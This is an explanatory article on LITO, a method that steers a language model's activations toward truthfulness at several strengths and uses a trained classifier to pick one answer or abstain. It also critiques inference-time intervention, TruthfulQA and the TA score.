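# LITO: choosing how strongly to steer a language model toward truthful answers

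## Steering a model toward truth, and the problem of a fixed strength

LITO (Learnable Intervention method for Truthfulness Optimization) is a technique for getting more truthful answers from a large language model without retraining it. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, presented it as a fix for earlier steering methods that push equally hard on every question. The four authors, at the University of Michigan, posted a preprint in May 2024, and the paper appeared that August in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. With LITO, a model answers the same question several times, and its internal state is pushed harder toward "truth" each time. A small trained classifier then helps to choose one of the answers or to reply "I have no comment".

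LITO takes its method of steering a model toward truthful answers from an earlier technique, inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues presented in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Most of LITO's strengths and weaknesses make sense only if the reader understands ITI.

### Finding truth in the activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. It uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Each layer contains attention heads that work in parallel. Each head brings information from other tokens to the current one and outputs its own small activation vector. LLaMA-7B, the open model from Meta on which Li and colleagues did much of their work,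 has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total.

One can test whether a head carries information about truth by training a probe on its activations. A probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the head's activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is true. If the probe accurately classifies answers outside its training set, the head's activations differ between true and false answers in a way that a weighted sum can detect.

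Li and colleagues took their true and false answers from *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, target common misconceptions, which a model trained to imitate web text tends to repeat. For example, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that it can help. Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. Each question comes with several correct and several incorrect reference answers.

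The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting something false, so a model that answered every question with "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore added a separate score for informativeness. The best model they tested in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

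On LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found that the probe on the best head classified answers as true or false with 83.3% accuracy, about 40 points higher than the rate at which the model itself produced true answers. They took this gap as a sign that the model has information about truth that does not reach its output. ITI is an attempt to bring that information out.

The gap is real but slightly overstated. A probe only has to classify a given answer as true or false, so guessing would be right about half the time, whereas a model writing freely has no such baseline. The 83.3% figure also comes from the best of 1,024 probes. When IBM reran the procedure on LLaMA-7B in *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, an undated notebook in its steering toolkit, the best head reached 79.7% and the tenth best 76.2%. Some of the signal may also come from style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and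 colleagues (2026) separated true from false answers in the benchmark's two-choice version 68.9% of the time without the question, using six surface features, chiefly negation words.

### How inference-time intervention works

ITI begins with data collection. Li and colleagues joined each question to one of its reference answers, ran the text through the model and recorded every head's activation at the last token of the answer. At that token, a head can draw on the whole question and answer. IBM held back 20 questions and got 2,539 true and 3,252 false examples from the remaining 797.

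ITI then trains one probe per head. Most of the probes have accuracy close to chance, and a minority do much better. ITI ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out examples and steers only the best K, since steering the weak heads as well would mostly add noise. Li and colleagues chose K = 48 for LLaMA-7B, which is fewer than 5% of its heads.

The intervention happens while the model is writing. For each selected head, ITI replaces the activation x with

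x′ = x + α · σ · θ

and it does so again at every token the model generates. Here θ is the head's truthful direction, a vector of length one that points from false toward true. The number σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, measured on the collected examples. It is there because heads work on different scales, and a shift that is huge for one would be trivial for another. The intervention strength α is the same for all selected heads. It counts standard deviations, so α = 15 moves each selected head's activation fifteen standard deviations along its truthful direction, which is far outside the range the head normally produces on the examples.

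The term α · σ · θ does not depend on the question, so once someone has fixed the heads, the directions and the strength, ITI adds the same vectors whatever the user asks. This means the method needs little computation and data. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, requires only a few extra additions per token, and can find the directions from a few hundred labelled examples. However, it cannot steer less strongly on questions where weaker steering would be enough.

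One obvious candidate for θ is the probe's own weight vector, the direction along which the classifier most sharply separates true from false answers. Another is the difference of class means, which is the head's average activation over the true answers minus its average over the false ones. Li and colleagues compared the two on True × Informative, the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores, which prevents a model from scoring well by giving uninformative answers. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 without steering, 34.8 when steered along the probe weights, and 42.3 when steered along the difference of means.

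The direction that best classifies true and false answers is much worse for steering than the difference of their means, which Li and colleagues used for ITI. Part of the reason may be that a classifier only needs a direction that separates the two groups. If both groups form long, slanted clouds, the direction that separates them best can point well away from the line joining their centres. Pushing an activation along it can then move the activation into a region where neither true nor false answers normally lie. The difference of means points from the centre of the false answers to the centre of the true ones. The result is a warning against assuming that an accurate probe's weights will steer the model well.

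They also tried ITI on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the reported score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. These are 2023 results on small models that newer ones have since superseded. TruthfulQA itself has become easier for strong models. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update, the benchmark's makers judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably already close to human performance on their new two-choice version. They added that the largest models were no longer the least truthful, as they had been in 2021. The LLaMA figures don't show how much ITI would improve a current model.

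### Why one strength does not suit every question

At α = 0 the model is unchanged. As Li and colleagues raised α, the True × Informative score rose, peaked and then fell. Beyond the peak the model could still become more truthful, but it also replied "I have no comment" more often, which the benchmark counts as truthful but which doesn't help the person asking. Li and colleagues described this as a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, controlled by α.

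The prompt and the data probably both contribute to the drift toward "no comment." The standard prompt for these experiments tells the model to interpret questions literally and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. Some TruthfulQA questions also have "I have no comment" as their best reference answer (one asks for a fact that all truthers know), and ITI includes these answers among the true examples it uses to compute its directions. The truthful direction therefore probably points partly toward declining to answer, so steering harder along it would make the model decline more often, whether or not it was about to say something false.

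Li and colleagues chose α = 15 and K = 48 for LLaMA-7B and used those values for all questions. That α is a sensible choice if a single value has to be used, because it gave the best average result, but an average can hide a lot of variation between questions. IBM's run of a multiple-choice test with the same settings gives some idea of how much. The model scores a point when it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than any of the incorrect ones, after an adjustment for answer length. The table shows the overall result and six of the categories.

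| Share of questions right, LLaMA-7B | Without steering | ITI, α = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| All 817 questions | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Superstitions | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Myths and fairytales | 19.0% | 52.4% |
| Misconceptions | 24.0% | 41.0% |
| Health | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| Conspiracies | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| Confusion over places | 46.7% | 6.7% |

Steering nearly tripled the score on superstitions but reduced it almost to zero on questions that invite confusion between places. The categories average only about 21 questions, so the result for any one of them is weak evidence. The overall gain of 6.5 points is also probably too high, because 797 of the 817 test questions had supplied the examples used to find the steering directions. But that overlap should have helped in every category, and several got worse.

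The table doesn't show whether the strength or the direction caused the problem, because IBM tested only α = 15. A lower strength might not have hurt answers to the questions about places, or the truthful direction might be wrong for those questions and hurt at any strength. The distinction matters a great deal for LITO, which varies the strength but keeps the directions it is given.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues steered Llama2-Chat-7B, a later chat model from Meta, at several strengths on individual questions from Natural Questions, a Google dataset of real search queries with short factual answers. The strength at which the model's answer became correct differed from question to question. For some questions, such as "What flag is red and has a gold star?", the model answered incorrectly at every strength they tried.

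A little notation shows how much room this leaves. Let c(q, α) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly at strength α, and 0 if it does not. With one strength for everybody, the best attainable accuracy is the largest average of c over the questions that any single α can give. If the strength may vary by question, the best attainable accuracy is the share of questions for which *some* α gives a correct answer:

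max over α of [average over q of c(q, α)] ≤ average over q of [max over α of c(q, α)]

The best fixed strength can match choosing the best strength for each question only if it gets right every question that any strength gets right. Suppose the model answers one question correctly only when steered lightly and another only when steered strongly. Any fixed strength will then miss at least one of them, while a method that chose well for each question would get both right. The examples from Natural Questions show that such cases exist, but they are too few to show how common these cases are, and therefore how much accuracy a fixed strength gives up.

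The right-hand side is also an upper bound, because it assumes someone can tell which answer is correct. In practice the system isn't given the correct answer, so a method that tries several strengths has to recognise a good answer from the model's internal states and probabilities. The flag question is harder because every candidate is wrong. The only truthful reply is "I have no comment", which the system should give only if it can detect that none of its candidates is trustworthy.

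## How LITO generates, judges and chooses answers

LITO tries five steering strengths on each question and compares the results, so the right strength does not have to be known in advance. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe the procedure in the preprint of their paper, *LITO* (2024). They steer the model with ITI, and for LITO itself they train only the classifier that judges the answers.

### Generating the candidates

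LITO starts by running ITI on the question five times, at α = 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Within each run, every selected head gets the same α. The heads and directions stay fixed, so the runs differ only in how far they push the activations. This can change the whole answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Several strengths can also produce the same answer word for word.

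LITO keeps the text of each answer, along with a confidence score and a vector that summarises the model's internal state while it was writing. The confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the steered model gave to the tokens it wrote. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The root corrects for length. Without it, long answers would nearly always score lower than short ones. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36, and so does a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.6 each. Their geometric means are 0.71 and 0.60, so the three-token answer gets the higher score.

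The summary vector comes from the model's last layer. The vector that a layer outputs for one token is called a hidden state, and in Llama2-Chat-7B it has 4,096 numbers. LITO averages the last-layer hidden states h₁ to h_T over the tokens of the answer:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Averaging across tokens gives every answer a vector of the same size, whatever its length, but loses some detail. When the answer is a name or a date, nearly every token affects whether it is right, but in a twenty-token sentence, a single token can make the answer false while contributing only a twentieth of the average.

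### How far α pushes

It is unclear how far a given α moves the activations in LITO. Li and colleagues multiplied α by each head's own standard deviation, σ, but the formula in the *LITO* preprint omits σ and adds α · θ. Taken literally, this formula moves every selected head by the same absolute distance. If α is 15, a head whose activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 along θ would move by 30 standard deviations, and a head with a standard deviation of 3 would move by five. The first head might then produce nonsense at a strength that barely affects the second.

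The omission may be only a matter of notation, though the evidence for this is weak. LITO's five strengths are centred on 15, the value that Li and colleagues chose for LLaMA-7B with σ included, and the same number would be unlikely to suit a formula on a different scale.

The preprint also describes the truthful direction as the weight vector of the head's probe, an option Li and colleagues had rejected in favour of the difference of means. If LITO steers along probe weights, its classifier has to choose among poorer candidate answers than ITI could supply. The paper's text doesn't settle either point, but the code would, and the published abstract gives its address.

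### Judging the answers in order

LITO feeds the five summary vectors, from the weakest steering to the strongest, into a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with one layer. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The memory is a list of numbers, and the network updates it at step i by the rule

memoryᵢ = forgetᵢ × memoryᵢ₋₁ + inputᵢ × newᵢ

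where the multiplication goes entry by entry. The values of forgetᵢ and inputᵢ, called gates, lie between 0 and 1, and newᵢ is the material that the current item could add. The network calculates all of them from the current item and from its own output at the previous step. A forget gate near 0 erases an entry of the memory and one near 1 keeps it, while the input gate controls how much new material goes in. An output gate then controls how much of the memory passes into the output for that step, mᵢ. Training sets the weights behind these calculations.

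A linear layer and a sigmoid function turn each output into a number between 0 and 1, the factuality probability:

fᵢ = sigmoid(w · mᵢ + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w and the constant b are the same for all five answers. The result is the classifier's estimate of how likely answer i is to be correct.

LITO uses an LSTM because the sequence of answers might carry information that no single answer has. Giving the same answer at every steering strength may mean something different from changing the answer each time, and the hidden states may also change in a recognizable way when steering takes the model from a wrong answer to a right one. An LSTM can pick up such patterns if they exist. But an ordinary LSTM reads in one direction only, so it rates the answer at α = 5, the one closest to what the model would have written without steering, from that answer alone, while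 its rating at α = 25 can draw on all five.

### Choosing one answer or none

LITO discards every answer whose factuality probability is 0.5 or lower. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest confidence score. If no answers remain, it outputs "I have no comment".

An invented example shows how the two numbers interact.

| Strength α | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
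| Factuality probability | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Confidence score | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

LITO discards the answers at α = 5 and α = 25 because the classifier rates them below 0.5. Of the other three, it returns the answer at α = 20, which has the highest confidence, 0.74. It does so even though the model was more confident at α = 5 and the classifier gave a higher probability of being correct at α = 15.

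LITO therefore uses the factuality probability only to rule answers out. Among answers that score above 0.5, it chooses by the model's own confidence alone, whether the classifier gave them 0.51 or 0.99. This makes the outcome sensitive to the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.6 would exclude the answer at α = 20, and LITO would return the one at α = 10. With a cut-off of 0.75, it would abstain.

Using confidence to choose the final answer makes some sense, since a model tends to spread its probability over many continuations when it doesn't know the answer. But a widespread misconception can also be a very probable continuation. Confidence is also hard to compare across steering strengths, because steering changes the model's probability distributions. A score of 0.74 at α = 20 and a score of 0.66 at α = 10 therefore come from different distributions. If strong steering made the distributions sharper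 in general, LITO would favour strongly steered answers for a reason unrelated to their truth.

The strength LITO "identifies" for a question is the α that produced the answer it picked, so it is known only after the model has written all five answers. Despite the word "learnable" in the method's name, LITO has no network that predicts the best α from the question.

The list of strengths also begins at 5, so the model's unsteered answer is not a candidate. In the notation of the previous section, the best accuracy LITO could reach with a perfect judge is

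average over q of [max over α in {5, 10, 15, 20, 25} of c(q, α)]

and a question that the model gets right only at α = 0 counts as a loss. Such questions may well exist, perhaps among those about places that ITI hurt in IBM's run. An unsteered sixth candidate would cost one more generation, and it would let the system leave the model alone when steering does harm.

### Training the classifier

The classifier learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect. To produce these answers, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took 3,000 training questions from each of three short-answer datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science exam questions). The model answered every question at all five strengths, giving 15,000 answers per dataset. For TruthfulQA, where answers are full sentences, they had only 408 training questions, half the benchmark, which gave 2,040 answers.

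Labelling that many answers by hand would be slow, and requiring an exact match with a reference answer would reject "the UK" where the reference has "United Kingdom". Fatahi Bayat and colleagues therefore used other language models to label the answers. Some labels came from a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa language model that classifies whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Others came from OpenAI's GPT-4. LITO's classifier learns any mistakes in these labels, because they are its only standard of correctness. It needs the labels and reference answers only during training, and judges answers to new questions from the hidden states alone.

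TruthfulQA raises a separate problem because the same 408 questions supplied the examples both for finding its truthful directions and for training the classifier. ITI pushes activations along directions fitted to the answers to these questions, so steering may work better on them than on new ones. The classifier then trains on hidden states that are not quite typical of those it will later receive. Splitting the questions between the two purposes would have avoided this, but each half would have been very small.

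Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also balanced the classes. If most of a model's answers are wrong, a classifier can get a good score in training by rating everything as wrong, and LITO would then abstain on nearly every question. Balancing removes that shortcut, but it changes what the factuality probability means. Suppose that the classifier trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and fitted them well, and that in real use only a share π of answers is correct. By Bayes' rule, an output of f then corresponds to a true probability of

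f · π / [f · π + (1 − f) · (1 − π)]

With π = 0.3, an output of 0.71 means a 51% chance that the answer is correct, and an output of 0.5 means a 30% chance. On a dataset where the model is usually wrong, a cut-off of 0.5 could therefore let through many answers that are more likely false than true. The output is useful for sorting answers, but it is not a calibrated probability.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained 20 classifiers, one for each combination of five models and four datasets. Each model needs its own classifier because the numbers in one model's hidden states have no fixed relation to those in another's. Training a separate classifier for each dataset was a choice, and it makes the method awkward to use in practice because a chatbot user doesn't say which benchmark a question resembles.

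### Does the sequence help?

To find out whether the LSTM was worth having, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues replaced it with a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that judges each answer singly and has no access to the other four. They compared the two on Llama2-Chat-7B across all four datasets, measuring accuracy and F1. The F1 score combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that the classifier accepts:

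F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

LITO kept the LSTM even though it scored lower on TruthfulQA, with an F1 of 55.7 against 59.8 for the network that judged answers singly. One plausible reason is the small training set. An LSTM has separate weights for each gate and for the new information it adds to its memory, all applied to a 4,096-number input, and 408 sequences may be too few to train them well. Long answers could also be a reason, if averaging over a whole sentence blurs the changes between strengths that the LSTM is meant to detect. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Both scores are low enough to mean that the classifier misjudges many answers on TruthfulQA, the benchmark for which ITI was first developed.

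Accuracy and F1 over a pool of answers also don't show whether LITO's classifier can tell good answers from bad ones to the same question. If the model's five answers to most questions are all correct or all wrong, a classifier could score well just by recognising hard questions, rating every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1. Those ratings would help LITO decide when to abstain, but not which answer to choose. Testing the classifier only on questions with both correct and wrong answers would show whether it can also distinguish between them.

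### Why five answers

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also examined how many answers to generate per question, k, on Llama2-Chat-7B before settling on five. Each added strength gives the model another chance to answer correctly, but also gives the classifier another answer to misjudge. LITO abstains only if the classifier rejects every candidate, so a single mistaken acceptance is enough to give the user a false answer.

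Take a question like the one about the flag in the previous section, which the model gets wrong at every strength, and suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of false answers. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of accepting at least one of k false answers would be

1 − 0.9^k

which is 19% for two answers and 41% for five. In practice the mistakes are far from independent, because the five answers come from the same model and often have the same wording. If the classifier always accepted or rejected them together, the chance would stay at 10% for any k. The true figure presumably lies between these extremes. So a larger k raises the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, and at the same time makes LITO less likely to abstain when it should. The best k depends on how good the classifier is, and a value chosen on one 7-billion-parameter model need not suit the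 others.

### What it costs

LITO generates k answers where plain ITI generates one, so with k = 5 it needs about five times the computation, a limitation that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge. Judging the answers adds little computation, because the model has already calculated the hidden states and probabilities while generating them, and a one-layer LSTM is tiny next to a model with billions of parameters. The five runs are independent, so a system with enough memory can run them in parallel and keep the waiting time close to that of a single answer, though the total computation stays the same.

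Training each classifier took three to five minutes, or less than two hours for all 20. Generating the answers to train them on took far longer, because it required 100 runs of one to two hours each, one for every combination of model, dataset and strength. Using LITO with a new model on one new dataset would therefore take five to ten hours of generating answers at that scale, plus the labelling, before the few minutes of training.

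## What LITO achieved, and what its score rewards

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested LITO on 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. The datasets (Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA) had also supplied LITO's training questions. Two of the models, GPT2-large and GPT2-XL, belong to a family that OpenAI released in 2019. The other three, Vicuna-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2-Chat, are chat models built on Meta's LLaMA family. All five are far weaker than current models.

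The LITO paper compares its method with five simpler ones. The first is the model without steering. The second is ITI at whichever single strength turned out best, which can only be known in hindsight, so ITI looks better here than it would in real use. The third takes a majority vote among the answers from different strengths, and the fourth returns the answer with the highest confidence score. The fifth does the same as the fourth but abstains if that score is below 0.6.

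This confidence threshold is the most informative comparison because it resembles LITO without the trained classifier. Both methods favour the most confident answer and can abstain, but LITO rejects answers using a network trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the threshold method uses a single number.

### How the TA score works

The main measure is the TA score, the geometric mean of truthfulness and accuracy. If a system answers a share a of the questions correctly and abstains on a share u, its accuracy is a, its truthfulness is T = a + u, and

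TA = √(a · T)

A system that never abstains has equal truthfulness and accuracy, so its TA score equals its accuracy. A system that always abstains gets a TA score of zero, whereas TruthfulQA's original truthfulness score would rate it as perfect.

A model's TA score can rise even when it gives fewer correct answers. A model that gets 30% of questions right and 70% wrong has a TA score of 30. If it then abstains on 40% of the questions, all of which it had got wrong, and on another 5% that it had got right, its accuracy falls to 25% and its truthfulness rises to 70%. Its TA score becomes √(25 × 70), or about 42.

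Some reward for abstaining is reasonable. Kalai and colleagues showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that when a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know", guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. On such a test, abstaining could lower LITO's score but never raise it.

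Their remedy is to state in the question how many points a mistake loses. For a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is one point at t = 0.5 and nine points at t = 0.9.

The TA score also puts a price on mistakes, though a hidden one. Take a small batch of answers of which a share p is correct. Abstaining on the batch lowers accuracy in proportion to p and raises truthfulness in proportion to 1 − p. The product a · T goes up if

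(1 − p) · a > p · T, which is the same as p / (1 − p) < a / T

So a mistake loses a/T points for every point a correct answer gains. For a system that has not yet abstained, a and T are equal, so the penalty is one point, and abstaining raises the score whenever an answer is more likely wrong than right. The penalty falls as the system abstains more. After the abstentions in the example above, it is 25/70, or 0.36, and abstaining raises the score only when an answer has less than a 26% chance of being right.

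The penalty for a false answer never exceeds one point, so the TA score suits uses where a false answer does no more harm than a correct one does good. It is a poor guide for uses such as medical questions, where one might want t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in advance, but the TA score doesn't allow this because its penalty also depends on how the system does on the rest of the test.

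### Scoring points by abstaining

When fewer than half of a model's answers are correct, it can raise its TA score by abstaining at random. If a model with starting accuracy a abstains on a random share u of questions, its accuracy becomes a(1 − u) and its truthfulness a(1 − u) + u. The best choice of u brings truthfulness to 50% and gives a TA score of ½√(a/(1 − a)). A perfect judge would withhold every wrong answer and no correct ones, for a score of √a. The table gives both scores for several starting accuracies.

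| Accuracy, never abstaining | TA with the best rate of random abstention | TA when abstaining on exactly the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.7 | 31.6 |
| 20% | 25.0 | 44.7 |
| 30% | 32.7 | 54.8 |
| 40% | 40.8 | 63.2 |
| 60% | 60.0 (no abstention) | 77.5 |

All of these gains are possible without any new correct answers. Random abstention can raise the score by at most about 7 points, and doesn't raise it once accuracy reaches 50%, while skilled abstention can raise it by up to 25 points.

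The choice of score can reverse a ranking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of deciding when Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, should answer, without steering the model. Its utility score follows the same logic as explicit confidence targets. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a mistake loses t and an abstention earns nothing. The paper averaged this score over t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, where a mistake loses roughly two and six times what a correct answer earns. One can also calculate TA scores from its results on 500 questions from an open version of Natural Questions.

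| Qwen3-14B on Natural Questions | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Utility | TA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the confidence target in its prompt | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 | 29 |
| Trained judge decides whether to show the answer | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 | 23 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Of the three systems, the one whose answers are wrong three times out of four has the highest TA score. Utility ranks that system last and the one that never answers first. Neither ranking is wrong, since they reflect different views of how bad a false answer is, but someone who reads a higher TA score as "safer to trust" could choose the worst of the three.

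Terven and colleagues graded by exact match, which rejects some valid answers. One person then reviewed grades that ChatGPT had proposed for a sample of the answers. With those corrections, the judge's utility rose to −0.004, still no better than not answering at all.

### The results

LITO had a higher TA score than the unsteered model in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat every baseline in 16. Averaged over the four datasets, LITO improved the score over no steering by 14.4 and 12.0 points on the two GPT-2 models, but by only about 3.6 points on the three newer models.

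| Models | Average gain in TA over no steering |
|---|---|
| GPT2-large and GPT2-XL | 13.2 points |
| Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama2-Chat-13B and Vicuna-7B | about 3.6 points |
| All five | about 7.4 points |

The two oldest models therefore account for about 70% of the total gain. Weak models give more wrong answers, and withholding those answers raises the TA score considerably, so a method that had mainly learned when to abstain would be expected to gain a lot on GPT-2. But the gains are too large to come from random abstention. Either the classifier could tell GPT-2's good answers from its bad ones to some degree, or steering produced more good answers, or both.

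On the three newer models, LITO scored only about 1.5 points higher than the confidence threshold. The threshold achieved roughly 2.1 points of LITO's 3.6-point improvement, or nearly 60%, without labelled answers or a trained network. It might have done even better with a cut-off fitted to each model and dataset, because different models' confidence scores are not on the same scale. LITO's classifier had that advantage because it was trained separately for each combination.

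A lead of 1.5 points is also small next to the sampling error on TruthfulQA, the smallest dataset. Training used half of its 817 questions, leaving at most 409 for testing, and a score near 40% on 409 questions has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Two methods tested on the same questions share some of that error, so the difference between them is less noisy than either score, but a single TruthfulQA result still isn't enough to tell which of two close methods is better. A smaller problem is that the LITO paper's text and results table are inconsistent about where the confidence threshold beats LITO with Vicuna-7B.

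The comparison with ITI is harder to interpret. ITI uses the fixed strength that turned out best, which makes it a strong baseline for testing whether one strength is enough. But LITO has a separate step for withholding an answer and ITI doesn't, so LITO can score higher on TA even if it never chooses a better strength.

### Better answers or more abstentions?

LITO could improve on a fixed steering strength by finding correct answers that the fixed strength misses, or by withholding wrong ones. The method is based on the idea that different questions need different strengths, which matters only for finding correct answers. A confidence filter on an unsteered model can also withhold wrong answers.

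One extra experiment would separate the two. LITO could run with abstention switched off, so that it returned its most confident answer whenever the classifier rejected all five. Call the accuracy of this version a₁, and let a₀ be the accuracy of ITI at its best fixed strength. If neither abstains, accuracy and TA are the same for both, and

TA of LITO − a₀ = (a₁ − a₀) + (TA of LITO − a₁)

The first bracket is the gain from choosing among strengths, and the second is the gain from abstention. The 20 published comparisons give only the total of the two.

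Fatahi Bayat and colleagues write in their abstract that LITO improves truthfulness "while preserving task accuracy", but in the paper they acknowledge that it loses some accuracy in exchange for truthfulness. Where accuracy falls and the TA score rises, the rise must come from truthfulness, and therefore from abstentions. Varying the strength might still help LITO find extra correct answers, but the final accuracy would not show this benefit if LITO then lost even more correct answers by abstaining too readily.

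The paper does not report how often at least one of the five answers was correct, which would be useful to know because no selector could exceed that share. Over a whole dataset, a method that selects among answers can be more accurate than any of its inputs. Suppose that steering at α = 5 gives correct answers only to the first half of the questions, and steering at α = 20 only to the second half. Each strength is 50% accurate, but a perfect selector would be 100% accurate. The paper's remark that such a method cannot beat the accuracy of its inputs is true of a question on which every candidate is wrong, but not of a whole dataset.

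The accuracy of each strength only loosely constrains this ceiling, the share of questions for which at least one strength gives a correct answer. If five strengths are each right on 40% of questions, the ceiling could be anywhere from 40%, when all five succeed on the same questions, to 100%. If the ceiling is close to the accuracy of the best fixed strength, varying α can gain almost nothing. A much higher ceiling would mean that LITO's classifier is the bottleneck and that a better one could find many more correct answers among the same candidates.

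Terven and colleagues tested how well a trained judge works without steering. They had Qwen3-14B answer each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions once and compared ways of deciding whether to show the answer. For the baseline, they asked the model whether its answer was true and converted its preference for "True" over "False" into a probability, calibrated on 500 labelled examples. The trained judge was a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, fine-tuned on 8,000 of the model's own answers labelled correct or incorrect.

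The judge showed 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The baseline showed 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. Since every method judged the same answers, the whole improvement came from better decisions about which ones to withhold. When Terven and colleagues also gave the baseline the judge's 8,000 labels, it did not improve. The baseline could only rescale one number, whereas the judge could learn new signs of error from the question and answer. LITO's classifier may have a similar advantage over the confidence threshold, because it reads a whole hidden state. If so, its 1.5-point lead could be real even if varying the steering strength contributed nothing.

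### LITO with a different steering method

LITO works with any steering method whose strength can be adjusted, so Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also combined it with representation engineering (RepE), introduced in *Representation Engineering* (2023). RepE finds its directions mostly without labels and shifts the hidden states of whole layers, while ITI shifts selected attention heads.

To find a direction for honesty, researchers run the same text through the model under two prompts, only one of which calls for honesty. Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes most of what the two have in common. Principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most, then extracts a single direction from many such differences. RepE first reverses the sign of every other difference. Otherwise the differences would all point roughly the same way, and the analysis,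 which usually begins by subtracting the average, would remove the direction it was meant to find. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The analysis doesn't determine which way along the line is "true", so a few labelled examples are still needed to settle that, and also to find which layer works best.

Steering adds a multiple of this direction v to the hidden state R:

R′ = R + c · v

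The coefficient c has the same role as α. As with ITI, v is the same for every question, which *Representation Engineering* acknowledges is a drawback. The paper also describes a stronger variant that recalculates the direction for each input by running that input under both prompts, which requires more computation.

LITO also improved the average TA score with RepE, but on TruthfulQA with Llama2-Chat-7B it scored 39.1, while the model without steering scored 42.6. Accuracy can never exceed the TA score, so LITO answered at most 39.1% of these questions correctly. If the unsteered model never abstained, its accuracy was 42.6%, so steering and selection together lowered accuracy by at least 3.5 points, and LITO's abstentions did not make up for the loss. The sampling error on some 400 questions is large enough that chance could explain part of the difference. But this kind of failure is also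 to be expected from a method that doesn't include the unsteered answer among its candidates.

The direction probably carried useful information. In *Representation Engineering*, the same Llama model answered 31.0% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions correctly when judged by the probabilities it gave the options. Using a truthfulness direction read from its hidden states raised this to between 55% and 59%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Choosing among written options is easier than composing an answer, so these percentages aren't comparable with TA scores. But they fit the paper's warning that a direction that works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. In ITI, too, the directions that classified best were worse for steering.

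### Using the classifier on other datasets

LITO has a separate classifier for each dataset. Those trained on TriviaQA worked well on other datasets, but those trained on TruthfulQA worked poorly. One likely reason is that TruthfulQA supplied far fewer labelled answers. TruthfulQA also focuses on misconceptions, so a classifier trained on it may learn the signs of a popular myth, which are of little use for spotting a wrong date.

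A cut-off may not transfer between trivia datasets even when the judge still ranks answers fairly well. Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated their judge on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to Natural Questions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, it rated the correct one higher 85% of the time on TriviaQA and 79% on Natural Questions, where the baseline did so 65% of the time. But at a confidence target of 0.65, nearly 46% of the answers it showed on Natural Questions were wrong, whereas a well-calibrated judge would have kept that below 35%. LITO's fixed cut-off of 0.5 could have the same problem whenever a model is right less often on the new questions than on those used for training.

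### Limits the authors acknowledge

Besides the extra computation needed to generate several answers, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues name three limits. One is that they tested LITO only on answers of a phrase or a sentence. A longer text, such as a biography, can contain twenty true statements and one false one, and neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes it well. LITO would have to return the whole text or withhold all of it.

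LITO also depends on the quality of the truthful directions. If a direction is wrong for some kind of question, all five candidates move the wrong way, and the classifier can at best reject them.

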